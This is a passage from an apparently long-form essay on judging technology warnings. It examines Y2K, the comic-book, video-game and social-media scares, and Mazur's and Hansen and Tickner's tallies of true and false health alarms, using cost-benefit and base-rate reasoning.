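Whether a check is worth its cost depends heavily on the fault rate. In late 1998, forecasters expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors built into other equipment, to fail. By the end of 1999, the estimate from tests was 0.001%. At a 2% fault rate, a check is worth its cost if a failure would cost at least 50 times as much as the check. At 0.001%, the failure would have to cost at least 100,000 times as much. People who ordered checks of every lift and fax machine in 1998 had good reason for concern, though better data later overturned it.

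Fix on failure has a weakness that Quiggin does not address. It works when the failure is obvious and the damage is easy to undo, as with a video shop's bill. The computer in Sheffield kept running and gave believable results, so for more than four months nobody knew there was anything to fix.

In *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years after the event, Quiggin concedes that the repairs were a success for programmers with critical systems, but complains that the same approach wasted time and money elsewhere. One reader replied that he had worked on software for medical laboratories in the late 1990s, and his team had found faults that would have affected a service with millions of patients in Queensland. The two accounts are compatible. Repairs to medical, payment and reactor systems averted some harms, although nobody can say how large they would have been. The prediction that society would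 collapse when embedded chips failed was a false alarm.

### The evidence each case left

The NIH researchers could repeatedly produce the event that people feared, on a small scale in a sealed laboratory. Regulators could then loosen the rules gradually and watch for illness. The year 2000, by contrast, arrived only once, and everywhere within a day. Setting a clock forward could reveal a fault in one machine, but there was no comparable experiment to test the claim that thousands of faults would combine into a catastrophe.

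The remaining evidence comes from comparison groups. Italy differed from the United States in its computers, its laws and the date it started work, so there are several possible explanations for why it avoided disaster. Small firms are a better comparison because they shared a power supply and banks with the large firms in their country that did prepare. Their experience is good evidence that small firms could wait, but much weaker evidence that banks could have, partly because small firms would have suffered if the banks had not repaired their own systems.

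Governments could have arranged a better comparison at little cost. An agency with thousands of minor systems could have repaired a random half of them and counted the failures in both halves. The Australian government budgeted $A544 million for its Y2K programme, and according to Quiggin its 17-page report on the results did not try to compare costs with benefits.

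## Fears about comics, video games and social media

The fear that comics or phones are harming children is harder to check than the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. There is no known date on which people can look for the harm, and the feared harms, such as delinquency or depression, have many other causes.

Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million by 1941. That year the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas in films and on the radio, and that many consumed them "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". Many parents today would be pleased if their child listened to radio plays.

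Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, argues that much the same thing happens with every new medium. Orben, a psychologist, named the cycle after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push a boulder uphill for ever, only for it to roll back down each time. It has four stages:

1. A new medium takes up more of children's time, and people link it to something that already worries them, such as crime.
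2. Politicians win attention by promising to protect children, but they leave scientists to find out what the danger is.
3. Scientists start studying the medium almost from nothing.
4. The evidence comes too slowly to guide policy. A newer medium appears, and the worry moves on to that.

Orben thinks research restarts with each new medium because the field has no shared theory. Studies try to answer a practical question about one product, so their findings do not carry over to the next. Researchers usually begin by asking whether the whole medium harms children in general, and later realise that the answer depends on the child and the content, and that troubled children may seek the medium out. Film researchers had reached this point by 1933, when they asked how effects varied with age, sex and past experience, but those who studied later media went back to the first question. Funding and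 prestige also go to people who study whatever the public is currently worried about.

If Orben is right, the fading of a fear is poor evidence that it was wrong. Research did not reassure the public in any of her examples. People stopped worrying about radio because they had started to worry about television. Orben does not conclude that new media are safe. She expects that someone will eventually invent a harmful one, and wants researchers to be able to spot it quickly.

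### Fredric Wertham's case against comics

Wertham, a New York psychiatrist, led the campaign against comic books. He had run clinics for the city's hospitals and courts and had started a psychiatric clinic in Harlem with volunteer staff. His book *Seduction of the Innocent* came out in 1954, the year a Senate subcommittee held hearings on comics and juvenile delinquency.

In sworn testimony to the subcommittee, Wertham called comics "an important contributing factor in many cases of juvenile delinquency" and said they mainly affected normal children. He also said that "Hitler was a beginner compared to the comic-book industry" (quoted in Hastings, 2022, *The Senate Comic Book Hearings of 1954*). Another psychiatrist, Lauretta Bender, testified that she had made Superman capes with her child patients and had seen nothing worse than bumps.

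Wertham did explain how comics could cause harm, saying that children copy what they read. He said that comics had taught him how to rob a locker at Grand Central station. His evidence that children often copied comics was much weaker. The subcommittee's report, *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 1955), cites a 1949 critique by the sociologist Frederic Thrasher, who complained that Wertham relied on a selected group of extreme cases. Wertham replied that he had studied thousands of children and compared delinquents with others, but he never published the figures.

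Those figures were essential, because nearly every child read comics. Carol Tilley, a library scholar, wrote in Boing Boing (2013) that more than 95% of elementary school children read them regularly. Even if comics had no effect, more than 95% of delinquents of that age would have been readers. Delinquency did rise as monthly circulation grew from about 17 million in 1940 to 68 million in 1953, but many other things increased over the same period, including the number of television sets.

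Most experts who advised the senators thought comics were unlikely to make a well-adjusted child delinquent. American Heritage's *funny business* reports that Wertham himself had designed a questionnaire for the subcommittee, in which nearly 60% of the psychiatrists who replied saw no link between comics and delinquency. He did not mention it when he testified. Many experts did worry that comics might encourage a child who was already disturbed or breaking the law, which was reasonable in 1954. The claim that comics were corrupting normal children on a large scale was unsubstantiated, and Thrasher had explained why five years earlier.

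### What Tilley found in the archive

Wertham's papers became widely available to researchers only in 2010. Tilley went to look for letters from librarians and noticed that the children's words in his files did not match his book. The University of Illinois' *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!* describes three of the cases:

- Carlisle, aged 15, told his counsellor that a comic had taught him about burglary. In the book, his words appear to come from five different boys. Wertham left out Carlisle's remark that he had also learned about robbery from films.
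- A 13-year-old boy on probation for sexual abuse appears in the book as a devotee of *Batman*. According to the notes, he preferred *Superman* and war comics, and the other boy had previously assaulted him.
- Wertham blamed comics for the truancy of Dorothy, aged 13. He did not say that she belonged to a gang, had a reading disability and had run away from home, or that he had never met her.

Tilley's discovery removes much of the evidence against comics, but it does not show that they were harmless. The senators had called for studies that followed children for years, but public attention soon moved to television. People now regard the scare as a false alarm mainly because generations of comic readers grew up without obvious harm. That seems enough to rule out a large effect, though it could not rule out a small one.

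### What the comics scare cost

The subcommittee rejected government censorship but concluded that the country "cannot afford the calculated risk" of giving children so much crime and horror. It wanted publishers to drop anything that might do harm, without waiting for proof. The publishers had already adopted a code in October 1954 that banned vampires, werewolves and any disrespect for police officers or judges. By the end of December, its administrator had demanded changes to 5,656 drawings, a quarter of them to "de-emphasize feminine curves". The code drove the horror publisher William Gaines out of comic books, and some publishers followed it until 2011.

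In terms of the first section's rule, the senators worried about L, the loss if comics were harmful, and hardly considered C, the value of the stories that nobody would now publish.

The hearings also uncovered much better evidence of another danger, which was that mail-order sellers were reaching children through comics. Comics carried advertisements for throwing knives and a rifle, and the sellers of such goods kept lists of the children who wrote in. One dealer in obscene books had bought 136,567 names and addresses, many of them from letters by comic readers. Children as young as nine received advertisements for sex literature. Accounts of the comics panic rarely mention this danger.

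### Violent video games

Researchers have studied video games far more thoroughly than comics, but for a long time they had a lot of freedom in choosing which results to report. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, note that researchers had used the most popular laboratory test of aggression in more than 125 papers and scored it in more than 155 different ways. A researcher who tries several scoring methods and reports the most striking result can find an effect that isn't there.

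Przybylski and Weinstein preregistered their study of violent games and teenage aggression, committing in advance to one plan of analysis. They asked 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds which games they had played most in the past month and for how long. They counted a game as violent if its official European rating included a warning about violence. To measure aggression, they had parents or other carers rate statements about the teenagers, such as "Often fights with other children or bullies them". The teenagers played violent games for about two hours a day on average, and those who played more were not significantly more aggressive.

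Critics of such null results reply that the effect is modest, so some studies will miss it. *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects* makes this argument and cites several meta-analyses (pooled results from many studies) that did find harm. The argument is plausible if the effect is very small. Earlier research had suggested a correlation of about 0.2 between violent games and aggression (0 means no link and 1 a perfect one), which Przybylski and Weinstein would almost certainly have detected with their sample of 1,004. But they would have had slightly less than an even chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06.

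Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships...*, pooled 28 samples, with about 21,000 young people whom researchers had followed over time. They found a correlation of 0.059 between playing aggressive games and later aggressive behaviour. In studies that used more of the best methods, such as independent ratings of the games, the correlation was 0.012, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation was also slightly smaller in longer studies, although harm that built up over the years should have made it larger.

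In a rival meta-analysis, Prescott and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.078 and concluded that the harm was real. The two teams disagree mainly about how to interpret such a small correlation. Drummond and his co-authors had decided in advance to treat correlations below 0.10 as too small to matter. One reviewer of their paper wanted a threshold of 0.04, and another wanted 0.2. The evidence is strong that violent games do not make the average teenager much more aggressive. A very small effect is harder to rule out, because flaws in the studies could produce or hide one.

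### The dispute over social media

The argument about social media also began with a small correlation. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Orben and Przybylski used three large surveys covering more than 350,000 American and British adolescents. There are many defensible ways to measure well-being and technology use and to adjust for differences between families, and one of the surveys allowed hundreds of millions of combinations. Orben and Przybylski ran thousands of them to find the typical result. Technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. According to a summary quoted in the magazine Future, low well-being was linked nearly as strongly to eating potatoes and more strongly to wearing glasses.

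The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt, with colleagues, objected that this average combined social media with television and girls with boys. It also adjusted for some factors that social media might itself have affected, which could hide part of the harm. When they reanalysed the same surveys in 2022, they found correlations of roughly 0.11 to 0.24 between social media use and poor mental health among girls. These would account for about 1% to 6% of the variation in their mental health.

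Orben's article on the Sisyphean cycle supports part of this objection. It advises researchers to specify which people and which uses they mean, rather than study "digital-technology use" as a whole. But a stronger correlation does not show that time online makes girls unhappy, since unhappiness may lead girls to spend more time online.

Haidt made the case against social media to a wide audience in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He argues that between 2010 and 2015 smartphones replaced a childhood spent playing with one spent online, so that children slept less, concentrated less well and spent less time with friends. Teenage depression and self-harm rose in several English-speaking countries at about that time. Among American girls aged 10 to 14, the rate of emergency treatment for self-harm nearly tripled between 2010 and 2020. Haidt also argues that a child who quits social media alone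 loses touch with friends, so families need to act together or through the law.

Candice Odgers, a psychologist who reviewed Haidt's book in *Nature*, replied that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects he described and had found either no effects or small, mixed ones. She thinks that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more, or differently. She also fears that blaming phones will distract people from other causes, such as violence, discrimination and economic hardship.

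Odgers is right that two trends rising together is weak evidence that one causes the other, as the case of comics and delinquency shows. Haidt's comparison of several countries is somewhat better evidence, because it weakens explanations that apply only to the United States. But it can't exclude causes that many countries share, including changes in how readily doctors diagnose depression and teenagers report it.

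### What happens when people give up their accounts

Experiments can show which way the effect runs. In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,700 American Facebook users and paid a random group of them to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. A larger team, working with Facebook's owner Meta, did the same for Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election. The last row of the table comes from a study by Luca Braghieri and colleagues, who compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times.

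| What changed | Who | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook for four weeks, 2018 | Adults | Well-being improved by 0.09 |
| Leaving Facebook for six weeks, 2020 | Adults | Emotional state improved by 0.06 |
| Leaving Instagram for six weeks, 2020 | Adults | Emotional state improved by 0.04 |
| Facebook arriving at a college, 2004–06 | Students | Mental health worsened by 0.085 |

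An effect of 0.09 standard deviations would be about 1.4 points on an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points. The effects are small, but they all point towards harm. However, some people who quit may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

Christopher Ferguson, a co-author of the video game meta-analysis, pooled 27 social media experiments in 2024. He found an average effect of 0.088, which he reported was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that Ferguson had combined experiments lasting a day with others lasting weeks, even though people may feel worse for the first few days after quitting. The average is almost the same as the effect in the 2018 experiment, so this dispute is also largely about how to interpret a small effect.

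None of the experiments in the table removed social media from a whole group of teenagers, which is what Haidt recommends. Someone who quits alone still has friends who spend the evening on their phones. The college study comes closer because Facebook arrived for everyone on a campus at once, but Facebook was much simpler then, and the students were older. Orben is helping to lead a trial in Bradford, England, designed to limit social media for whole school year groups chosen at random. This should test Haidt's argument more directly.

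### Australia's minimum age

Australia has tried something close to Haidt's proposal on a national scale. Since December 2025, its law has required the major platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The country's online safety regulator published its first figures in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026):

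| Under-16s | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents over a similar period. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the under-16s among them still used the restricted platforms. Some used fake accounts, and others used a friend's or relative's account. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and did not change among 12- and 13-year-olds.

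These figures measure use, so they do not show whether the law has improved anyone's mental health. Even a good mental health survey would probably not have found an effect so soon. The share of children with accounts fell by about ten percentage points. If losing an account helps a child as much as leaving Facebook helped the adults in 2018, average mental health across the whole age group would improve by only about 0.009 standard deviations. Researchers would need to survey nearly 200,000 children before the ban and another 200,000 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that.

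The government defends the law by comparing it to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). A drinking age can be worth having even though many teenagers break it. But the comparison assumes that social media is harmful, as alcohol is, which the law's critics dispute. If mental health does not improve over the next few years and the platforms still do not keep most children out, supporters will be able to blame weak enforcement.

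### What a small average can hide

An average effect does not show how the harm is spread. Well-being would fall by 0.05 standard deviations on average in each of these cases:

- Every teenager loses 0.05.
- One in ten loses 0.5, and the rest are unaffected.
- One in ten loses 1.0, half gain 0.1, and the rest are unaffected.

Few people would want a law to prevent the first. The third is a serious danger to a minority of users, while most enjoy the product or hardly notice it. Real effects may be mixed in a similar way. When Ine Beyens and colleagues asked 63 Dutch adolescents about their moods several times a day, 46% tended to feel better after browsing social media, 10% felt worse and 44% felt no different. The sample was small, and the study measured short-term moods rather than illness.

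A small shift in the average can also change how many people fall at the extremes, as it did with lead and intelligence. If 5% of teenagers are depressed enough to need treatment and everyone's mood drops by 0.09 standard deviations, the share rises to about 6%, assuming moods follow a bell curve, which means about 10,000 more teenagers in every million need treatment.

These possibilities are reasons to look for the children who are worst affected, but they are not evidence that many such children exist. Researchers would also find a small average effect if there were no harm and their methods were slightly biased.

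### Why a feed is different from a comic

Every reader of a comic saw the same pages. Publishers printed at least 300,000 copies of an issue, waited three or four months to learn how many had sold, and could not tell which pages each child had lingered over. A social media platform, by contrast, records what each user watches and for how long, and uses this to choose what to show next. The aim is often to keep people watching, which does not necessarily make them feel better.

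The senators' experts thought comics were most dangerous for children who were already troubled, but comics were not directed to those children in particular. A social media feed can direct harmful material to them without anyone intending it. If a girl who is anxious about her weight pauses on videos about dieting, the software may show her more of them, and more extreme ones. Evidence that a fixed story does little harm to the average reader is almost no help in judging this danger. The mechanism is a good reason to worry about social media, though it does not show how often the harm occurs. The same software could also learn that another girl feels better after watching videos of dogs.

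Skeptics point out that critics of earlier media also gave reasons why the medium they feared was different from those before it. In 1935 the director of the Child Study Association of America warned that radio was worse than anything before it, because "no locks will keep this intruder out". Wertham said that no home was secure while the neighbours' children read comics, much as Haidt says that one family cannot solve the problem alone. Wertham also wanted a law against displaying comics to children under 15, according to WNYC's *Senate Subcommittee on Juvenile Delinquency*. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* reports that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to think it corrupts the young.

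This history is a good reason to distrust an adult's feeling that phones must be ruining children, but a weaker reason to dismiss a proposed mechanism of harm that researchers can test. Radio's critics were right that it entered the home as no earlier medium had. Their mistake was to assume, without checking, that this difference was harmful.

Social media companies could test whether their products cause harm more easily than anyone else. As with Ethyl and leaded petrol, much of the best evidence about the product depends on the company that sells it. For a week in 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users without telling them, so that some saw fewer cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones. Those who saw fewer cheerful posts used fewer positive words themselves, though the effect was tiny. Many people were angry about the experiment, but no psychologist outside the company could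 have measured that effect. A platform could run similar tests with willing users, measure their mental health for months and publish the results for those most at risk.

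## How many past warnings proved true, and what set them apart

The warnings about boilers, power looms and comic books are well known partly because of how they turned out, so counting such cases would not show how often warnings prove true. A fair count needs a list of warnings compiled without regard to outcome. The closest thing to such a list is *Technology and Social Shock* (1977) by Edward Lawless, a collection of public alarms about technology.

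Lawless's team began with more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology had worried part of the public. They chose 45 to study in detail, aiming for a representative set but without following strict criteria. They left out transport accidents, industrial fires and dangers to workers, so the trainmen and the men who died making tetraethyl lead would not have qualified.

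In 1977 it was too early to tell whether many of the warnings were right. Mazur (2004) therefore re-examined 31 of the cases in *True Warnings and False Alarms*, with at least thirty years of hindsight. All were health warnings from 1948 to 1971, including those about DDT, fluoridated water, nuclear weapons tests and the contraceptive pill. A notice for a seminar on the book, Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004), also mentions asbestos, thalidomide, X-rays and mercury pollution. Mazur, an engineer and sociologist, judged 18 of the warnings true and 13 false.

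That makes 58% true, but 31 cases are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample of all the health alarms of the period, the share of those alarms that proved true could easily be anywhere from about 41% to 75%.

The count also records only whether warnings came true, but some false alarms were reasonable at the time. In 1945 the U.S. Public Health Service began adding fluoride to the water of two cities, planning to compare tooth decay there with that in other cities for ten years. By 1951, little more than halfway through the experiment, it was urging the whole country to add fluoride. Mazur (1996), in *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?*, calls this reckless by modern standards and doubts that anyone would approve the plan today on the evidence available then. Some opponents reportedly believed that fluoride made people susceptible to communism, but others had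 good reason to ask what a small daily dose of a known poison would do over a lifetime.

### The early signs

Mazur wanted to know whether people could have told the true warnings from the false ones at the start. He coded each case for features that were visible early, including who raised the alarm, what biases its main supporters had and how the media covered it. The table gives the main results, mostly as reported in *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book in the magazine *Resources*.

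| Feature of the early warning | Relation to whether it was true |
|---|---|
| It came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution | True more than twice as often as warnings from officials or campaigners |
| Few other health scares were in the news | More likely to be true |
| It received a lot of news coverage | None |
| Its source or journalists made unusual efforts to publicise it | None |

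The source of a warning probably matters because scientists who publish in the usual way must collect data and face their colleagues' criticism before reporters hear about the danger, while an official or a campaigner can go to the press with only a suspicion.

Isolated warnings may have done better because people demand less evidence for a new scare when it resembles one they already believe. In the 1950s the American left campaigned against radioactive fallout while the right campaigned against fluoride. Few people belonged to both movements, but Mazur found their arguments almost interchangeable. Both movements claimed that distant authorities were exposing everyone to tiny doses of an invisible poison that built up in the body and might cause cancer. By the early 1960s, people were ready to believe a warning about another invisible poison.

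Hype did not predict whether a warning would prove true or false. This is another reason not to judge warnings by wild language, which Goode lists among the signs of a moral panic.

The signs have important exceptions. In *Silent Spring* (1962), Rachel Carson warned that DDT and other pesticides were killing wildlife and might be giving people cancer. She was right that DDT harmed wildlife, although both signs counted against her. She had scientific training but, as Resources points out, was not a researcher at a scientific institution. Her warning was not isolated either, since her readers remembered a true alarm about thalidomide, a tranquilliser that caused birth defects, and a false one about weedkiller on cranberries.

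The older case of the radium dial painters fits the signs well. Between 1917 and 1924, about 800 young women in New Jersey painted watch dials with radium, shaping their brushes with their tongues. Harrison Martland published a series of studies of them from 1925, and by 1931 eighteen of the women had died. He warned that ten micrograms of radium in the skeleton could kill, at a time when most experts thought low exposures were safe. Employers changed their dial-painting methods, but doctors went on using X-rays to treat acne and infected tonsils, including in children.

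Every case in Lawless's collection had reached the popular news, so Mazur's results do not apply to warnings that never got that far. William Mansfield Clark, for example, sent his 1922 memo about leaded petrol to a superior, not to a newspaper. *Choice*, a magazine for librarians, remarked in its review of Mazur's book that nobody had made a comparable study of ignored warnings that later proved true. Such a study would be hard to do, because somebody would also have to search the files for ignored warnings that proved false.

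### How a verdict changes

Hindsight does not settle every case. By the late 1960s, three-quarters of Americans were consuming cyclamate, an artificial sweetener used mainly in diet drinks. On 1 October 1969, Jacqueline Verrett, a scientist at the Food and Drug Administration, said on television that chicken embryos became deformed when she injected cyclamate into the eggs. Viewers naturally thought of thalidomide (Mazur and Jacobson, 1999, *Looking Back*).

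Two weeks later Abbott Laboratories, which made cyclamate, released a study it had commissioned. Researchers had fed 80 rats large amounts of cyclamate mixed with saccharin, another sweetener, and eight of them developed bladder tumours. American law barred the FDA from approving a food additive that caused cancer in animals, so the government took cyclamate off the market.

Later research undermined the evidence against cyclamate. Scientists stopped relying on the egg test because an egg has no placenta and because animals that ate cyclamate did not have deformed young. By 1982, about twenty further feeding experiments had found no cancer, and two attempts to replicate the original rat study had failed. In 1985, the National Academy of Sciences concluded that cyclamate does not cause cancer by itself, but it wanted more research on whether cyclamate helps other substances cause cancer.

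By then there were new suspicions. A chemical that the body makes from cyclamate shrank animals' testicles at high doses and seemed to raise blood pressure. The American ban was still in force in 1999, when more than fifty other countries allowed the sweetener. Mazur and Jacobson write that its defenders see a new charge appear whenever someone refutes the last one, while its critics think any of the charges might prove true.

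Researchers have concluded that cyclamate does not cause cancer or birth defects "as once feared". That conclusion addresses the specific warning people gave in 1969. The broader question of whether cyclamate is harmless may never be settled.

### Eighty-eight alleged overreactions

Critics of precaution say it leads governments to regulate dangers that don't exist. When the European Environment Agency was preparing its 2001 volume of missed warnings, its editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable.

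For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as overreactions. Most came from four works, one of which was Mazur's book, so the two counts overlap. Hansen and Tickner explain the method and print the full list in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the agency's 2013 volume.

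They then checked each case against a definition. A regulatory false positive has to meet two conditions:

- Authorities suspected that an activity posed a risk and took measures to reduce it. A ban, a restriction or a warning label counts, but a decision to do more research does not.
- Later evidence gives at least "high confidence", which they define as 67% or more, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk.

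Only four of the 88 cases met both. The numbers in the table come from adding up their list.

| Verdict | Cases | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | There was a hazard, and people or nature were exposed to it | Acid rain, which damaged mountain forests in the eastern United States |
| The jury is still out | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Someone raised an alarm, but no government acted on it | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
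| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics dismissed one harm and overlooked another | Nuclear power, where critics discussed radiation near the plants but not the waste |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Acting against one risk could create another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | The case meets the definition | Cancer warnings on saccharin |

Some complaints about unfounded scares were odd, including one about nitrites in cured meat. Nitrites prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, but in the body they can form chemicals that cause cancer. In 1978 American regulators told bacon producers to use less nitrite, rather than banning it, and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the harmful reaction. Twenty years later, cured meat contained about a fifth as much nitrite and was still safe from botulism. Yet one book listed nitrites among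 the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times".

Three of the four accepted cases concern saccharin, irradiated food and maize. Saccharin carried a cancer warning in the United States from 1977 because it gave rats bladder cancer, but scientists later found that the mechanism in rats probably does not operate in people. The FDA withdrew its approval of irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving young. It was then slow to approve other irradiated foods, even as evidence of their safety grew. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture arranged for extra maize planting because it expected a fungus to ruin the crop again. The fungus returned but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

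### The swine flu programme of 1976

The fourth case began in January 1976 at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, where twelve soldiers fell ill with a new strain of influenza and one died after a forced march. The strain, which doctors called swine flu, resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19.

Experts had several reasons to expect an epidemic the following winter. New strains had typically appeared at a low level late in one season and spread widely the next. Major epidemics had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, which suggested an eleven-year cycle. Another theory was that dangerous strains came back every sixty or seventy years. And every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic.

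The concern was well founded, but these reasons for it were weaker than they looked. Three epidemics provide only two intervals, which is very little evidence for a cycle. The record of new strains was probably biased, because a strain that infected a few people and died out would usually have gone unnoticed. Doctors at Fort Dix may simply have detected such a strain when earlier doctors would have missed it.

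In March an advisory committee favoured vaccinating the whole population. One member suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The minutes show no real discussion of this idea. According to some accounts, the director of the Center for Disease Control and a few others considered it during a break and decided that distribution would take too long. That had happened in 1957, when doctors gave only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks began.

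President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate all 200 million or so Americans. "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution," he said later. Congress approved the money with little debate. Meanwhile, British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms. A study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild.

About 40 million Americans had the swine flu vaccine before officials suspended the programme in December 1976. Some of those vaccinated had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare illness of the nerves. Doctors had reported 107 cases, including six deaths. The rate of the illness was about one case in 100,000 to 200,000 among vaccinated people and less than one in a million among the rest. Swine flu did not return anywhere that winter.

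The cost-benefit rule from the first section helps to judge the decision. Federal and state agencies spent about $125 million on the programme, and more than 4,100 lawsuits cost roughly another $100 million, so C was about $225 million. The milder of the two previous pandemics, in 1968, had cost the country $3.9 billion. If the vaccine would have prevented a similar loss,

C/L = 225 million / 3.9 billion ≈ 6%.

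So even with the lawsuits included, the programme was worth its price if the chance of a pandemic was above about 6%. Counting deaths from Guillain-Barré syndrome does not change this much. At the observed rate, vaccinating 200 million people would have led to 1,000 to 2,000 cases of the syndrome. If 6 in every 107 patients died, there would have been about 55 to 110 deaths, compared with the 33,000 Americans killed by the 1968 pandemic.

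Hansen and Tickner reasonably conclude that the decision was not obviously wrong, even in hindsight. But the rule compares vaccinating everyone with doing nothing, and the committee could also have stored the vaccine. Storing it would have cost almost as much at first, but nobody would have fallen ill from it while the country waited. The harder question was how many more people would die because of the delay if the epidemic came, and the committee should have discussed that openly before ruling out storage.

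### What the definition leaves out

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives", meaning missed warnings. Their list does not support the comparison, because they did not count missed warnings in the same way. It does show that critics of regulation often chose poor examples. The critics could pick their best cases, yet at least 28 of the 88 supposed false alarms involved real risks. Hansen and Tickner suspect that some companies deliberately encourage claims of false alarm.

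So few false positives were found partly because of how the term was defined. A rule that cost billions to prevent a trivial harm would not count as a false positive, because the harm is real, yet critics object to harsh regulation of small dangers as well as imaginary ones. Acid rain counts as a real risk although most forests were not known to be suffering from it, but that classification does not establish whether the controls were worth their cost.

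Soon after the original study appeared, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox called it an excellent idea but objected that it used questionable criteria to label very uncertain risks as "real" (Cox 2007, *Regulatory False Positives*). The study's list gives his objection some support. For example, it gives the flavouring monosodium glutamate the same "real" label as asbestos in schools and global warming.

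The definition also excludes false alarms that led to no regulation, even if they did serious harm. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet* of 12 children with bowel problems and autism. Parents or doctors recalled that the first signs of autism had appeared within two weeks of MMR vaccination. Large studies later found no link between the vaccine and autism, and ten of the paper's authors withdrew their support for its interpretation in 2004. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010.

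Health agencies recommended the vaccine throughout, so Hansen and Tickner classify the scare as an unregulated alarm. But vaccination rates in Britain fell because parents were frightened, which left more children exposed to measles. A count of regulatory mistakes leaves out this harm. The unregulated alarms also include a real danger, the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that seriously injured many women.

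The largest group is the 32 undecided cases. Cyclamate is one of them, although Mazur and Jacobson had concluded that it did not cause the harms people feared in 1969. Mobile phones are another. By 2013, most official reviews had found no danger from less than ten years of use, but there was too little evidence about longer use. Some small studies had reported slightly more brain tumours among long-term users.

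There is now much better evidence about mobile phones. In 2024 Ken Karipidis and colleagues reviewed 63 articles about people exposed to radio waves for the World Health Organization. They concluded with moderate certainty that mobile phones probably do not cause brain tumours, and they found no increase in risk among people who had used them for longer. In a companion review of animal experiments, published in 2025, Meike Mevissen and colleagues found strong evidence linking radio waves to two kinds of tumour in male rats. The human studies matter more here because they measure the harm phone users feared. The brain tumour warning now looks much more like a false alarm than it did in 2013, but the rat findings leave some doubt.

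Hansen and Tickner also suggest that false positives may do less lasting damage because regulators can quickly correct them. That was true of the swine flu false alarm, which was over within a year. But the FDA withdrew its approval of irradiated bacon in 1968 and did not allow irradiated spices until 1983, and the cyclamate ban remained for many years after the evidence stopped supporting it. People harmed by an unnecessary ban often don't know it, since nobody can identify who would have avoided food poisoning by eating irradiated chicken.

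### The rate depends on the list

A base rate is the share of cases in a group, called a reference class, that turned out a given way. False alarms made up 13 of Mazur's 31 cases (42%), while regulatory false positives made up 4 of Hansen and Tickner's 88 (4.5%). Most of this difference comes from what they counted. The last three rows of the table leave out the trade-offs and the cases with too narrow a definition of risk.

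| Reference class | False alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mazur's health warnings | 13 of 31 | 42% |
| All alleged overreactions | 4 of 88 | 4.5% |
| Only those judged real risks or regulatory false positives | 4 of 32 | 12.5% |
| The same, plus the unregulated alarms, all counted as false | 15 of 43 | 35% |
| The same, plus the undecided cases, all counted as false | 47 of 75 | 63% |

The share of false alarms is 4.5% if none of the undecided cases were false alarms and 63% if all of them were, but neither is likely. Adding the unregulated alarms to the decided cases gives 35%, fairly close to Mazur's 42%.

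Even if every case is coded correctly, a list of past warnings has to suit the question it is used to answer. For judging a new health warning in the newspaper, a list of newspaper warnings like Mazur's is a better starting point. The 88 cases are more useful for judging a lobbyist's complaint about over-regulation. Neither list is a good guide to warnings about a technology that does not exist yet, because both consist mostly of suspicions about products and pollutants that people were already exposed to.

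### From a base rate to a judgement

Early signs can adjust a base rate. The calculation is easiest with odds, which compare the number of true warnings with the number of false ones:

new odds = old odds × (how common the sign is among true warnings ÷ how common it is among false ones).

Mazur's count gives starting odds of 18 to 13. Suppose that a new warning has some sign that is three times as common among true warnings as among false ones. The three is invented. The new odds are

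18 × 3 to 13 = 54 to 13,

so the chance that the warning is true is 54/67, or about 81%, up from 58%.

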